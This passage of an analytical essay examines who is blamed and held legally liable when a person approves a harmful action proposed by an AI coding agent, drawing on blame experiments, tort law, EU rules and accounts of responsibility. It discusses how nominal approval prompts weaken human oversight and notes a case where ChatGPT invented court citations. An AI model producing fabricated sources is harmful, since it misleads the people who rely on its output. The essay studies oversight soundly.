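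Beckers and colleagues conclude that the public blames drivers out of proportion to their ability. The experiment doesn't fully support that, because Robyn was less able to respond because of her distraction, and readers may regard distraction as a fault in itself. Her reduced ability could have lowered the blame while her distraction raised it by the same amount. The researchers' model tries to separate the two effects, but readers who think "she couldn't react, and that was her own doing" are taking her ability into account. The office manager's case is different because she can't read code even when she concentrates.

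Ability did matter in another experiment, *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024), which used a mushroom-picking game. People blamed each party according to how far it seemed obliged and able to prevent the error. They blamed themselves more if they thought they could have recognised that the AI had misclassified a mushroom. Being unable to identify a mushroom is hardly a lapse, which may be why ability counted there and not in Robyn's case. If that is right, the office manager's best defence is that she never had the skill to check the script, and saying she was tired after thirty requests might not help her.

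### An AI system in place of a colleague

Drivers have a legal duty to watch the road, which may explain part of the blame they get. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied blame in an office setting in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*. In their stories, a two-member team processes loans at a bank and makes a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they can repay. The team is either two humans or a human and an AI system, and readers don't learn which member did what.

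In the second study, 602 people divided responsibility between the two members on sliders from 0 to 100. When both members were human employees, they split it almost evenly, giving the first employee 51 to 54 points. When an AI system replaced the second employee, the first employee's score rose to about 65. It rose by nearly as much for a trivial filing error as for falsified financial information. Across all four studies, with about 1,800 participants, replacing the colleague with an AI system added 7 to 14 points to the human's share.

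Nyilasy and colleagues' explanation is that people see an AI system as having little freedom to act, because it works within limits that others have set, and see the human as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. This perception accounted for a bit under half of the effect in the second study. The researchers measured the perception but didn't vary it, so they can't be sure that it affects the judgment. They also didn't preregister the studies.

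The sliders also let readers divide blame only between the AI system and the employee. Readers could not blame the bank that had set up the team or the company that had sold the bank its software, so every point they took from the AI system went to the employee. A reader who thought "you can't blame a computer" had to move the slider toward the human.

### When the machine or its maker gets more blame

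Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues found nearly the opposite of what Awad and Levine found, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. Their participants read about crashes, caused by either the automation or the driver, in cars that drive themselves under a human's supervision. People blamed the automation and its manufacturer more for crashes the automation caused than they blamed the driver for crashes the driver caused. They also thought the automation's crashes were more severe and less acceptable, and that the victims should get more compensation, whether the crash injured or killed someone.

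Liu's team attributes this to emotion, since a crash caused by a machine seems to provoke stronger negative feelings, and anger makes people judge more harshly. They warn that the public may overreact to such crashes, while Awad and Levine worry that the public will underreact.

Much of the conflict comes from how many mistakes each scenario involved. Liu's participants knew that either the automation or the driver had caused the crash. When only one driver erred in Awad and Levine's scenarios, readers also blamed that driver heavily, even if it was a machine. Awad and Levine identify a machine overriding a careful human driver as the case most likely to cause a public outcry. Readers blamed the machine less only when a human had also failed. A smaller disagreement remains. Liu's team found that people blamed machines more than humans for comparable crashes, while Awad and Levine found almost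 no difference.

Confirmation prompts could therefore help a supplier reduce the blame on its agent. The supplier doesn't have to deny that the agent made a mistake; it only has to persuade people that the user made one too. People may blame the agent less if they hear "the agent proposed deleting the records and she approved it" than if they hear "the agent deleted the records", because the first account adds a failure by the user, even though the agent did exactly the same thing.

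People may also blame a human less for a machine's failure if the human had no duty to supervise the machine. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports three studies with 628 people about humans and machines that acted independently of each other in driving, medicine and the military. In the first two studies, people assigned extra blame for breaking a norm, and did so equally for humans and machines.

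The same distinction could explain why Arnestad and colleagues found that people held the manufacturer more liable than the car's owner, when Robyn's score was so far above her manufacturer's. The owner had bought a car that was supposed to need no driver, whereas Robyn had agreed to supervise hers and the car had asked her to take over. The researchers also asked different questions. Readers can think a large company should pay for the damage and still be angrier with the person in the car, so they may put more on the company when asked about liability and more on the driver when asked about responsibility.

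The way an experiment collects its answers can also affect how much blame a company gets. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people blame an AI more if they think of it as having a humanlike mind. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, the company's share of the blame fell when participants had to divide the blame among the parties, but not when they rated each party separately. Asking for shares can therefore make blame appear to move from company to machine simply because the shares have to add up. The bank study has the same weakness, but Awad and Levine's studies don't, so the drop they found in the machine's blame is more convincing, at least among online workers.

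In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) told 513 Americans about a farm where Jarvis spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot, and participants judged the action about equally wrong in all three cases. Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made by far the largest difference, and whether anybody fell ill made little. This is encouraging for approvers who didn't know what they were approving. But nobody had asked Jarvis to confirm anything, whereas someone who clicks "approve" seems to be claiming to know what they are approving.

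### How supervisors judge themselves

People who oversee AI systems also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather or a broken camera, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen showed six actions, and an AI system greyed out any it classified as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six choices and others with four, two or one.

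Participants with a single choice could accept the action that the AI had left open or reject everything, much like an approver. They rejected everything in only about 3 percent of their decisions. They were faster and more accurate than the other participants because the AI always left the correct action open in the first nine flights. On the tenth, every option led to a crash, and the participants then rated who was responsible.

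Participants with one choice felt clearly less responsible than everyone else, less knowledgeable, and less like a cause of the crash. The number of choices accounts for roughly a third of the variation in how responsible people felt, by a standard measure for ranked data. Participants with two choices felt about as responsible as those with six. The developer's rating didn't change. The paper's abstract says the AI's rating didn't change either, but the results report a difference between participants with one choice and those with six.

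Faas and colleagues point out that a designer could exploit this by adding a second option that isn't a real choice. Two buttons marked "approve" and "reject" might make someone feel more responsible than a single "OK" without making them any better able to judge the action. They didn't test this, and their participants were amateurs with no real drone at risk.

Other studies found that working with AI makes people feel *more* responsible. When Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 people to imagine themselves on the bank team, those with an AI teammate gave themselves 48 points, and those with a human colleague gave themselves 41. Piotr Gaczek and Grzegorz Leszczyński found a similar pattern among managers making ethically questionable marketing decisions, according to the Poznań University of Economics and Business' *How artificial intelligence is reshaping accountability*. The bank participants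 could imagine that they had been free to overrule the AI, but the drone participants had just learned over ten rounds that they had no other option. The office manager's afternoon was more like the drone task, because she had also experienced how little her approvals involved.

If so, approvers may be surprised by how others see them. The manager might feel that the agent had decided and she had merely let it proceed, while her colleagues remember that she could have rejected the action. This would be bad for safety as well as unfair, because someone who doesn't feel responsible has less reason to check. But this prediction combines the drone study and the manual-mode study, which used different people and tasks, and nobody in either was approving a coding agent's work.

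### The effect of a click

None of these experiments varied whether a person had approved the harmful action, so none isolates the effect of approval. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) studies a system fairly close to an AI agent that needs approval. In its story about a bank hack, either the user gives the instructions and the AI carries them out, or the reverse. But someone who instructs an AI to hack a bank came up with the idea, whereas an approver responds to the agent's idea.

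A direct test would cost little to run. One group of readers would learn that the office manager's agent had deleted the customer records without asking her. A second group would learn that she had approved the deletion after the agent showed her only the file name, and a third that she had approved it after the agent listed every file it was about to delete. All three groups would rate, on separate scales, how much they blamed the manager, her employer and the supplier. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of a nominal approval, and comparing the second and third would show whether observers care about what she could see.

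Existing studies give a decent reason to expect that the click would add blame, because even an unused manual mode does. The results from Robyn's readers and the mushroom players conflict on whether a bad prompt would excuse the approver. This disagreement is the most important one for nominal approval, because it determines whether an approver can defend herself by showing people what was on her screen.

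### From vignettes to real accidents

Random assignment makes these experiments good evidence that particular details affect people's judgments. But Awad and Levine found very different gaps in blame using the same basic question, so we shouldn't expect the results to predict how much blame an actual approver will get. They acknowledge that their participants knew the crashes were invented, but argue that this matters less when people judge others than when they predict their own behaviour.

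A vignette also gives readers settled facts, such as that both drivers failed or that Robyn was thinking about dinner. After the Tempe crash, investigators needed months to establish facts like these. If observers first hear about an incident from the supplier, they may never learn the detail that would have changed their minds.

Jurors get far more information than study participants do. They hear witnesses and legal instructions, argue with each other and have to agree on a verdict. Beckers and colleagues didn't tell their participants how badly people supervise automation, and they leave open whether knowing this would have shifted the blame. Plaintiffs suing a carmaker would make sure the jury heard it. The Key Largo jury put most of the fault on the driver but still awarded punitive damages against Tesla, and a blame scale would have captured only the first of those decisions.

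Employers differ even more from the people in these studies. An online volunteer loses nothing by blaming the bank or the software company. A manager who investigates the lost customer records may have chosen the agent himself, and might have to explain that choice to his own boss if the approver turns out not to be at fault. He also has to decide what to do about the office manager, not just rate her blame out of 100. Blaming her slightly more could lead him to dismiss her if he was already considering it, but make no difference if she is the only person who knows how the invoices work.

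## What an approval does to legal liability

The approval log alone may be enough for the office manager's boss to blame her. In court, her approval matters a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the legal question.

Suppose the deleted records included the only complete accounts of a landscaping company, which paid the manager's firm to keep them. The landscaper spends $40,000 rebuilding the accounts and wants someone else to pay for it. It has never used the agent, accepted the supplier's terms or seen a confirmation prompt.

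The landscaper will probably turn to the manager's firm first, because the two have a contract. If the firm promised to keep the accounts safe, it broke that promise no matter who or what deleted them, and the approval makes no difference. But many contracts promise only reasonable care, or limit what the firm has to pay. The landscaper would then have reason to sue in tort, the branch of law that deals with harm between parties who may have no contract. American tort law varies by state, but the main steps are similar in nearly all of them.

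### Whether the manager was negligent

To win a negligence claim against the manager, the landscaper must show that she owed it a duty of care, that she breached the duty, and that the breach caused the loss. Herbosch (2025) points out in *Liability for AI Agents* that the duty comes from the relationship between the parties, such as doctor and patient, and that using an AI agent doesn't create a new one. Clicking "approve" therefore doesn't mean the manager owes a duty of care to every stranger whose data the agent might handle. American courts also sometimes refuse compensation for negligence when the loss is purely financial. The claim against her could fail on either ground before the court examines the log.

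If it survives, the court will compare her conduct with what a reasonable person in her position would have done. Courts often use the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is smaller than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

Suppose it costs $20 of a colleague's time to check a script, and one script in a thousand would destroy something worth $40,000. The expected loss is $40, so skipping the check is careless. If only one script in ten thousand is that dangerous, the expected loss is $4, and skipping the check is reasonable. The manager couldn't tell which case she faced, because the window showed only a file name. Her firm could have covered all thirty of that afternoon's requests with a backup service for a few dollars a month, so the formula makes a stronger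 case against the firm than against her.

Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, argues that the formula fails when a person has to verify something they cannot perceive, because B "effectively approaches infinity". That is true if the manager has to read the script herself, but she could have rejected it or asked for help, and neither is an infinite burden. Htin argues more convincingly that when nobody can say in advance how much checking is reasonable, courts are inclined to infer from the accident that somebody should have checked more. A log that shows a two-second approval will make them more likely to infer this.

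Herbosch sees a good case for slightly relaxing the standard of care for people who oversee repetitive, routine tasks, partly because people who see frequent warnings learn to ignore the important ones. This would help the manager, but it would be odd to extend the same leniency to her firm, which sent thirty requests to one person in an afternoon. Herbosch doesn't distinguish the person who approves the requests from the company that chose the agent, because the deployer in the article's main examples is a single person, such as a doctor or a driver.

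The approval is a human act the landscaper can complain about, and it shows that the manager had a chance to stop the deletion. The landscaper still has to show that a reasonable office manager would have stopped it.

### Why the employer may have to pay either way

Employers are generally liable for wrongs that their employees commit in the course of their work. Answering a prompt from a tool the firm provided is plainly part of the manager's work, so the firm pays if she was negligent.

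Her click can make the landscaper's case easier. If the agent had deleted the accounts without asking, there might have been no careless employee for the firm to answer for, since software cannot be negligent. The landscaper would then have had to prove that the firm itself was careless. A firm that adds a human approver to reduce its legal exposure may instead give plaintiffs an employee whose negligence it must answer for.

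The landscaper can also sue the firm for its own negligence. Herbosch says a deployer must choose an agent suited to the job and supervise it diligently. If nobody can meaningfully supervise the agent, the question is whether the deployer should have started or kept using it. The firm can therefore still be liable even if the manager did nothing wrong. Her inability to read code is a decent defence for her, but it counts against whoever gave her the job of approving scripts.

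An employer that has paid compensation can sometimes claim the money back from the careless employee, though employers rarely try. An independent contractor is more exposed to lawsuits, because an injured customer who can't make the client pay has more reason to sue the contractor personally.

### Whether the prompt itself was defective

The landscaper could also sue the agent's supplier under product liability, the law on harm from defective products. Courts have traditionally thought of products as physical objects, but Herbosch expects them to treat AI agents as products too, although a supplier that runs the agent itself and charges for the results could argue that it provides a service.

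A bigger obstacle is that American product liability law consistently excludes purely financial loss. The landscaper would have to persuade the court that its accounts were property and that the agent destroyed them. The approval doesn't affect this question, and the case could fail on it alone.

If the case continues, the wrong deletion alone won't prove a defect, because every agent makes mistakes. Under the design test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the landscaper must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Herbosch notes that the alternatives can include interfaces that make human oversight easier. In this case, the window could have listed the files, or the coding agent could have moved them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days.

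The supplier will answer that the prompt was its safety feature and that the manager failed to use it properly. But the landscaper's complaint is about the quality of the prompt, and the manager's approval shows only that the prompt appeared.

Suppliers can also point to their warnings. Herbosch suggests that a supplier whose agent seems unsafe may avoid product liability by warning adequately about the risks. Under the Restatement's commentary, however, warnings do not replace a reasonably safe design. The warning must also, in Herbosch's view, reach both the person using the agent and those responsible for overseeing its deployment. A line in the terms of service reached whoever accepted them for the firm, perhaps years before the manager joined. If the prompt had included a warning that the script would permanently delete 4,000 files, her approval would be strong evidence for the supplier.

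The approval would matter less if the fault lay in the model's training, for example if mislabelled data had led the agent to mistake customer records for duplicates. Herbosch argues that courts could treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, for which a supplier is liable however careful it was. There is no established case law on this, so the landscaper's lawyers would be taking a risk by relying on that argument.

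### The argument that her decision broke the chain

A supplier could concede that its prompt was defective but argue that the defect was not a legal cause of the loss, because the manager's decision came between the two. American lawyers call such an event a superseding cause. Airbus made a similar argument about the pilots of Flight 447, and the Paris appeal court rejected it.

American courts usually accept the argument only if the later act was extraordinary or hard to foresee. A supplier that designs an agent to stop and wait for a click would struggle to argue that the click was extraordinary. Herbosch also notes that negligence law requires only the general kind of harm to be foreseeable. It is easy to foresee that people will sometimes approve a harmful deletion they don't understand. The argument would be much stronger if the window had listed the landscaper's accounts and the manager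 had approved the deletion to settle a grudge.

When an employee approves an AI agent's action, her firm gains nothing from calling her decision a superseding cause, because the law treats what she does at work as the firm's own conduct.

Defendants have also been tempted to argue the opposite, that the AI acted on its own and so no human or company caused the harm. A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. Neither the supplier nor the manager's firm could therefore argue in a Californian court that the agent had autonomously caused the loss.

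California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI agent acted by itself, but it expressly leaves them free to argue about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. A supplier can therefore still argue that a customer's employee approved the action. This makes a record of approval somewhat more valuable to suppliers in California than it was before, and the law does little to protect the person who gave the approval.

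### Dividing the loss by percentage

If several parties were at fault, a jury can divide responsibility among them, as the Florida jury did in Benavides v. Tesla. Suppose it assigns 30 percent to the supplier, 60 percent to the firm for the manager's carelessness and its own, and 10 percent to the landscaper for not keeping a copy. The landscaper recovers $36,000. The manager's approval may affect how the supplier and the firm split that sum, but it doesn't reduce the total, because she didn't work for the landscaper. States differ on whether the landscaper can collect the whole amount from one defendant, which matters a great deal if the firm can't pay.

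The approval can cost the firm far more when the firm is the one suing. Suppose the firm lost $40,000 in the deletion and sues the supplier to recover it. The manager's carelessness then counts against the firm, and the result depends heavily on which state's law applies.

| Rule | Firm recovers if 30 percent at fault | Firm recovers if 60 percent at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault | $28,000 | $16,000 |
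| Modified comparative fault, the rule in most states | $28,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence, the rule in a few states | Nothing | Nothing |

If the jury sees from the log that the approval took two seconds and raises the firm's share of the fault from 30 to 60 percent, the firm would recover $12,000 less under pure comparative fault. Under the modified rule, it would recover nothing, a loss of $28,000.

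Herbosch argues that the care we expect from a deployer should increase with how much information the supplier provides. On that view, the firm's share should be fairly small here, since the supplier gave the firm's employee only a file name. The rule would also give suppliers a reason to improve their prompts, because a well-informed approver would carry more of the loss. But this is a proposal about what the law should encourage, and a jury might still give more weight to the word "approved" than to how little the employee was told.

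The supplier might add that the firm accepted the risk by using the agent. Herbosch says this defence, called assumption of risk, can stop deployers from recovering damages from developers. But courts generally require that the claimant knew about the risk, and knowing that agents sometimes make mistakes is different from knowing that this script would delete the accounts.

### Losses that contract terms can shift

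The table above leaves out the firm's contract with the supplier, which will often matter more than the percentages. If the contract caps what the supplier owes at the $600 the firm paid in fees, the approval usually makes little difference to how much the firm can recover from the supplier.

That limit doesn't bind the landscaper, who never agreed to it and can seek the full amount on any valid claim against the supplier. But the terms may also require the firm to reimburse the supplier for claims by outsiders. The supplier would then pay the landscaper and recover the money from the firm, if the firm still had any. The manager would not normally owe the supplier anything under those terms.

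Courts refuse to enforce some contract terms. In the United States, they can strike out an unconscionable term, which roughly means one that is grossly unfair and that a party had little choice but to accept. In California, companies also can't use a contract to exempt themselves from liability for their own fraud or wilful injury. In the EU, a standard term does not bind a consumer if it creates a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith.

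Lawmakers give businesses much less of this protection than consumers because they assume businesses can read and negotiate contracts, though few small firms have ever negotiated with a large AI supplier. A consumer who clicked "I agree" and later "approve" may therefore be in a better position than a three-person office that did the same.

### European rules on compensation

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It entered into force in December 2024, and governments have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that suppliers place on the market after that date. It also counts software as a product, which had been disputed. IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists stand-alone software, software as a service and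 AI systems among the products it covers.

The directive would not help the landscaper. Only natural persons can claim under it, and the European Parliament's official summary, *Liability for defective products*, says the directive covers lost data only if they "are not used for professional purposes". Even a self-employed gardener, who is a natural person, could not claim for lost business accounts.

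The result could be different if the agent had wiped a private client's family photographs. The client could claim from the supplier of a defective agent without proving that the supplier had been careless. Under the directive, an outsider's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what the supplier owes, so the manager's approval would not reduce the client's compensation. The supplier also could not exclude its liability to the client by contract. But if the client had been running the agent at home and had carelessly approved the deletion, a court could reduce or refuse his compensation. As in American law, an approval weakens a claim most when the person who gave it is also the victim.

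The directive also gives victims some help with proof. Htin writes that a court must presume that the AI caused the harm if technical complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove. The directive is slightly stricter, because the claimant must also show that the causal link is likely. The same rule applies to proving a defect, which could help someone who has no access to the agent's code.

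The landscaper might have gained more from a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the EU proposed in 2022 and later abandoned. It dealt with claims based on fault, such as negligence. It would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*. The Commission signalled in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states, as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports. The Commission's *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), published on 6 October, made the withdrawal official. A European business that loses its data in this way therefore depends on its contracts and on national fault rules, which differ between countries.

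### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to forbidding nominal approval, at least for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Awareness is a weak remedy, since an approver may know that she is tired and clicking too fast and still carry on.

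Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". An employer who gave the job to someone who couldn't understand the system's output and had no one to ask would struggle to meet this requirement. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. The logs could help an approver show what was on her screen, if the system recorded it.

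These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and assessing people's creditworthiness. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

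An agent that tidies an office's files would not normally be high-risk, so the manager could not rely on Article 14 or 26 even after 2027. Her firm does have a more general duty under the Act. Until July, it had to ensure, as far as it could, that its staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now has to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and a short training video might be enough.

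A company that breaks the Act's oversight rules can be fined, but the Act doesn't entitle an injured customer to compensation or give an approver a defence. At most, someone suing under national law could use the breach to help show that the company was careless.

### When a human merely adopts the machine's decision

European data protection law already limits one kind of nominal approval. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can usually ask for a human to intervene.

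Under guidelines from European data protection regulators, a company cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee click "approve" on each decision. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender refused the loan. SCHUFA said the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the law could leave people unprotected, because the agency knew how the score worked but had made no decision, while the lender had made a decision it could not explain.

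The judgment matters for nominal approval because the court looked at what actually determined the outcome, not just at who acted last. But the court didn't say how much independent thought a lender's decision needs to count as a human one, or decide whether a particular employee's review was good enough. The law firm DLA Piper thinks that, in practice, the AI Act and data protection law increasingly call for the same kind of human oversight.

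The German loan officers who had to justify decisions they could not override are a clear example of what Article 22 of the GDPR is meant to cover. A customer who asked for human intervention and got one of those officers would not have received what the regulation entitles them to. Article 22 does not help the office manager, though, because it protects the people whom decisions are about, and deleting a folder is not normally a decision about a person.

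### Clinicians as liability sinks

Doctors often have to approve or reject what an AI system recommends, and some scholars fear that doctors will become "liability sinks", held liable for errors that began in the software. Htin gives the example of a hospital that uses AI to find tumours from patterns that no human can see in a scan. The hospital then asks a doctor to verify the result, but it would have had less reason to buy the system if the doctor could do so reliably.

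American product liability law can add to the pressure on doctors. Herbosch notes that a manufacturer of a medical product may sometimes satisfy its duty to warn by warning the doctor rather than the patient. The warning protects the manufacturer and makes the doctor responsible for taking the risk into account. A doctor who avoids AI may not escape liability either, because Herbosch thinks failing to use it could become negligent where it outperforms people. So a doctor could face a claim for following an AI's bad advice, rejecting its good advice, or not consulting it.

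Ordinary malpractice law gives doctors a better defence than this suggests. It requires them to act as a reasonably competent doctor would in the same circumstances, so failing to save a patient or making a wrong decision isn't negligent in itself. If competent colleagues would also have trusted the system, the doctor who did so was probably not negligent, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the supplier. Doctors are probably most at risk of becoming liability sinks when they could have caught the error with an extra ten minutes that the hospital's schedule didn't allow.

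Htin illustrates the general pattern with Rafaela Vasquez, the Uber safety driver, and gives no example of a court that has made a doctor pay in this way. The fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about how courts will treat doctors.

### Lawyers who sign for invented cases

Few people feel the same sympathy for lawyers who file court documents with citations that an AI system made up. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. One of them, Steven Schwartz, had used ChatGPT for research, and it had invented several court decisions. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing without checking whether the decisions existed.

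LoDuca's position looks a bit like the office manager's. He signed work that he hadn't done and that a machine had partly produced, and he trusted a colleague with decades of experience. But he could have looked up each decision in a legal database within minutes, so the burden of taking precautions (B in the Hand formula) was tiny. He also had the training to understand what he found and full authority to refuse to sign, so his approval was careless rather than nominal.

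His signature also had a settled meaning. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances. Judges and opposing lawyers rely on that certification. The manager had made no comparable promise about the script.

How easily the work can be checked matters at least as much as the professional duty. Doctors have professional duties too, but they can't look up whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour. The lawyer's responsibility also becomes less clear as checking takes longer. It takes minutes to find out whether a decision exists, and perhaps an hour to find out whether it supports the argument. A law firm that gave a junior lawyer one afternoon to verify two hundred AI-generated citations would still have a signature on the filing, but it would deserve a good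 part of the blame for whatever the junior missed.

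## When an approver deserves blame, and how much control approval gives

Peter LoDuca deserved blame for his signature because he could easily have checked the citations. The office manager couldn't check the script because she couldn't read code, but she knew that and clicked "approve" anyway. A court could make her firm pay without deciding whether she deserves any blame, and her colleagues could blame her unfairly.

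### Control and knowledge

On the standard view, described in the Blog of the APA (2023), you are morally responsible for an outcome only if you controlled the actions that caused it and were in a position to know what you were doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of responsibility usually describe people whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. Clicking "approve" doesn't have such consequences, because what happens next depends on a script that the approver didn't write.

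Someone who meets both conditions can still be blameless. Porter and colleagues say that control and knowledge make it reasonable to ask a person for their reasons. Resentment or punishment is fair only if the person also fell short of a duty, or of the care we expect people to show each other. A vet who puts down a dying dog controls what happens and knows what she is doing, but nobody should resent her.

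In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) asked the practical question of when a human overseer reduces the risk from an AI system, and reached similar conditions. The overseer needs causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work is only a "pseudo-option", though an unattractive option still counts as real. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would avert it. The third condition is self-control, the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out, which a severely sleep-deprived person may lack. Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to do the job properly.

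On this account, someone who has causal power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and someone who also has fitting intentions is effective at reducing it. So an overseer who fails because she lacks the necessary knowledge isn't morally responsible for the failure. A supplier contradicts itself if it admits that users don't understand its prompts but insists that the prompts make users responsible. Someone who could have prevented the harm but didn't care to is most clearly to blame.

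Faas and colleagues suggest that an overseer's limited knowledge may matter less when the aim is to improve performance rather than prevent harm. That is reasonable, but a supplier that adds a human to improve performance shouldn't later treat that person as having been responsible for stopping the accident.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient", because it depends on the context. Their account is flexible as a result, but two people can accept every definition and still disagree about the office manager.

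### Three people and the same deletion

Suppose the same script deletes three years of customer records at each of three small businesses. At the first, the office manager approved it after seeing only a file name. At the second, a developer fluent in reading code approved it without opening the link to the full script. At the third, a freelancer had turned off all confirmation prompts a month earlier so that the agent could work overnight.

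| | Office manager | Developer | Freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Could reject the script | Could reject the script | None that night, but chose the settings |
| Knowledge | A file name | The script was one click away | None that night, but knew the prompts were off |
| Self-control | Weakened after thirty requests | Intact | Intact when choosing the settings |
| Fitting intentions | Yes | Doubtful | Depends on the reason and the precautions |

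The office manager could have stopped the deletion, but she couldn't tell this script from the thirty before it. The best argument for blaming her is that she knew this and could have refused to approve it. But the same argument applied to every request she saw that afternoon. Rejecting them all would have been safe, but it would have amounted to refusing the task. I would blame her for not telling her boss that she couldn't judge the scripts, but for little else.

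The developer is a much better target for blame, although the wording of the knowledge condition matters. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge. Read literally, this means the developer isn't responsible because he never opened the script, which would make carelessness an excuse. The version on the Blog of the APA requires only that he was in a position to know, and he was. He does have a small excuse. Sterz and colleagues note that people who see a system's output first tend to notice whatever agrees with it, so a description such as "removes duplicate files" would have made checking feel unnecessary. But if he knew that the folder held customer records, he had a good reason to look anyway.

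The freelancer had neither control nor knowledge when the script ran. Any blame has to come from the decision to switch off the prompts.

### Blame for an earlier choice

Devitt (2022), writing about soldiers who work with AI, holds that uninformed people aren't blameworthy unless their own actions kept them uninformed. Similarly, drunk drivers may be unable to brake in time, but they are at fault for their earlier choice to drink and then drive.

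The freelancer chose to be uninformed, but whether this was a fault depends on what else the freelancer did. Someone who gives an agent full access to the only copy of a client's records and then goes to bed can foresee that something valuable might disappear. Giving the agent a copy and keeping a backup protects the client better than clicking through prompts, as the developer did. Switching off prompts is therefore weak evidence of carelessness until we know what the agent could access.

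The developer's earlier choices are harder to judge. If he had opened the first two hundred scripts and found nothing wrong, he had learned from experience that checking was a waste of time. Sterz and colleagues discuss this "learned carelessness", which resembles the complacency of Uber's safety drivers. They say that it could be a problem of self-control or a sign that the person's intentions no longer fit the job. They don't say which, but whether he deserves blame largely depends on the answer, because losing self-control is at least a partial excuse, while ceasing to care about the job is a fault.

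*The perfect technological storm* has the same ambiguity in its account of "moral complacency", a state in which AI systems lull people into abdicating responsibility. This describes complacency both as something that happens to people and as something they do. A sensible test for blame is whether the person could have noticed the habit and corrected it. A developer who realises that he hasn't opened a script all week can open the next one, but an employee who has to answer two hundred requests a day may notice the same habit and be unable to change it.

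An earlier fault of this kind is hard to find in the office manager's case. The supplier chose to show her a file name, and her firm chose to send her the requests. She could have asked for training, but she would first have had to foresee that a tool for tidying folders could destroy the firm's records.

Blaming people for earlier faults also shows how much blame depends on luck. If the developer's fault was failing to open scripts, he was equally at fault on the days when the scripts were harmless. An employer who waits for a deletion and then punishes one person is punishing the result rather than the fault. To punish the fault, the employer would have to reprimand every developer who doesn't check scripts, including those who have never lost a file.

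### Accepting the role of approver

A different argument relies on consent. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds the user ultimately responsible for using the service in the first place. In its view, users who accept the terms become responsible for using the service safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. But it concedes that people often accept terms "with only half a thought in the distant past".

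The argument works fairly well against the freelancer, who chose the agent, accepted its terms and expected to keep the benefits. It works less well against the office manager, who probably never saw the terms.

She may still have duties that she never agreed to. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on the philosopher Michael Hardimon's view that some obligations come with a social position rather than a contract. A university supervisor owes her students attention whether or not anyone wrote this down. Similarly, an office manager has some duty to protect her firm's customer records. If she had approved a prompt that said "delete all customer records", saying that she only runs the office would be a poor defence.

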